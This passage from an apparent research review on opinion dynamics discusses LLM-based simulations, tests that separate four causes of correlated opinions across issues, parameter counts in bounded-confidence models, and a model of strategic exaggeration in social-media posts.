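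Simulations of several issues have an additional weakness, because a language model has learned from its training text which opinions usually go together. If agents who support higher taxes come to support migration, they may be repeating that pattern instead of producing it through their conversations. Researchers could test this with invented issues that have no familiar political side. They could also rerun the simulation with different language models, as *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) does for opinion dynamics in general. Until then, MTOS is best read as a source of hypotheses to test on people, which is how *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) treats its own simulation.

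### Four causes of the same correlation

Real data have a different problem, because a correlation in a survey could come from any of several mechanisms. The following tests could separate them:

| Cause | Test | Result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-issue coupling | Show a random half of participants an argument about taxes that mentions no party and no other issue | Their views on migration shift too, before they talk to anyone |
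| Shared contacts | Assign people at random to discussion groups | Each group develops its own combination of views |
| Platform sorting | Survey the same people before and after they change platforms | The correlation changes on each platform but not in the whole population |
| Party cues | Survey people before and after a party changes its position on one issue | Its supporters follow, whoever their contacts are |

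The sign of the correlation also helps show which mechanism links the two issues. If an argument that most people accept connects them, the sign should be the same everywhere. If people follow party cues, it should match the parties' programmes, so it could be positive in one country and negative in another. If the correlation comes only from shared contacts, its sign could differ between isolated groups in the same country, depending on the views their members happened to start with.

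Unlike the other three, platform sorting doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose a platform has 400 users, 100 for each combination of views on taxes and migration, so the correlation between the two views is 0. If the 200 users who support one and oppose the other leave for a new platform, the correlation becomes 1 on the old platform and −1 on the new one, but stays 0 across all 400 users.

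No single test is conclusive. An argument for higher taxes may remind people of a party even if it doesn't name one, so the results of the first experiment could partly reflect party cues. Adding a third group that sees the same argument with the party's name attached would show how much the name matters. The causes can also reinforce each other, for example if people choose a platform for its politics and then adopt the views of the contacts they make there.

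### Counting the parameters

Richer models can fit more patterns, so a good fit is less convincing. The simplest models have very few free parameters, meaning values the modeller can adjust to match data. Starnini and colleagues list none for the voter model and one for the majority rule. The next table counts them for one plausible bounded-confidence model, assuming that all agents share the same values and that the modeller already knows the networks and the starting opinions.

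| Parameter | One issue, one network | Two issues, two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to influence, for each issue | 1 | 2 |
| Confidence bound, for each issue on each platform | 1 | 4 |
| Push towards one answer, for each issue on each platform | 1 | 4 |
| Issue shares | 0 | 2 |
| Cross-issue coupling | 0 | 2 |
| Weight of the other issue in judging similarity | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **15** |

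Each issue's shares add up to 1, so only two issue shares are free. Coupling also needs two parameters, one for the effect of each issue on the other. Two separate single-issue models would have six parameters, so the combined model adds nine. With five issues on four platforms, the total would be 81. If people also differed in how important they find each issue, as in Bartel and colleagues' model, two issues would add another parameter for every person.

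A survey of two issues gives an average and a spread for each, plus one correlation. That is five numbers, or ten if researchers survey the users of two platforms separately. A model with 15 parameters could match those ten numbers with many different settings, so a match would be weak evidence about which mechanisms are real. The same problem weakens the fits to election surveys. Repeated surveys of the same people would help, because a model would then have to match how opinions changed as well as where they ended up.

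A richer model doesn't need all these parameters. Li and colleagues' model has three, regardless of the number of issues, and only ω describes how the issues are connected. The issues are separate when ω = 1, so researchers can estimate ω from data and check whether a value below 1 predicts opinions better.

That check should rely on data that were not used to choose the parameters, because a combined model that includes the separate models as special cases can always fit the original data at least as well. A fair comparison would be to fit both to the first year of a survey and see which better predicts the second. If the separate models predict it as well, they are good enough for that purpose.

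### Why posts are not direct readings of opinion

Even a test with good data on posts could fail if people don't post what they think. Bartel and colleagues assume that people don't lie. In the model by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, where agents exaggerate to sway the consensus, an agent with a true opinion θ posts the following on each platform:

r = y + (1 + a/c)(θ − y)

where y is the consensus that results, a is the agent's influence through that platform, and c is the cost of misreporting there. Everybody exaggerates in the direction they already lean, and most where they have a lot of influence or where lying is cheap.

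In an example with six agents and two platforms, the true opinions span 2.5, while the posts span 3.63 on one platform and 3.83 on the other. The most extreme agent has a true opinion of 1.5 but posts 2.49 and 2.77. A researcher who treated these posts as true opinions would overestimate polarisation on both platforms and might wrongly conclude that the agent holds two different opinions.

Comparing the agent's posts on the two platforms shows only where the agent has more to gain from exaggerating, relative to the cost, and not the agent's true opinion. Even a researcher who knows the consensus and the agent's influence can't work out three unknowns from two posts: the true opinion and the cost of misreporting on each platform.

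Exaggeration could also create apparent alignment, although the model has only one issue. In the imaginary Town 1, the true correlation between the issues is 0. If Ana and Dev, who each take the same side on both issues, post opinions twice as strong as their real ones while Ben and Cara post honestly, the correlation between the issues in the four people's posts is 0.6.

These results are theoretical, and they assume that people know how much influence they have and care about the overall consensus. People who mainly want approval might tone down their views. A change in platform rules could test the results. If a platform began to require real names, misreporting views there would probably become riskier. Posts there should then become more moderate, while the same users' answers to a confidential survey should not change.
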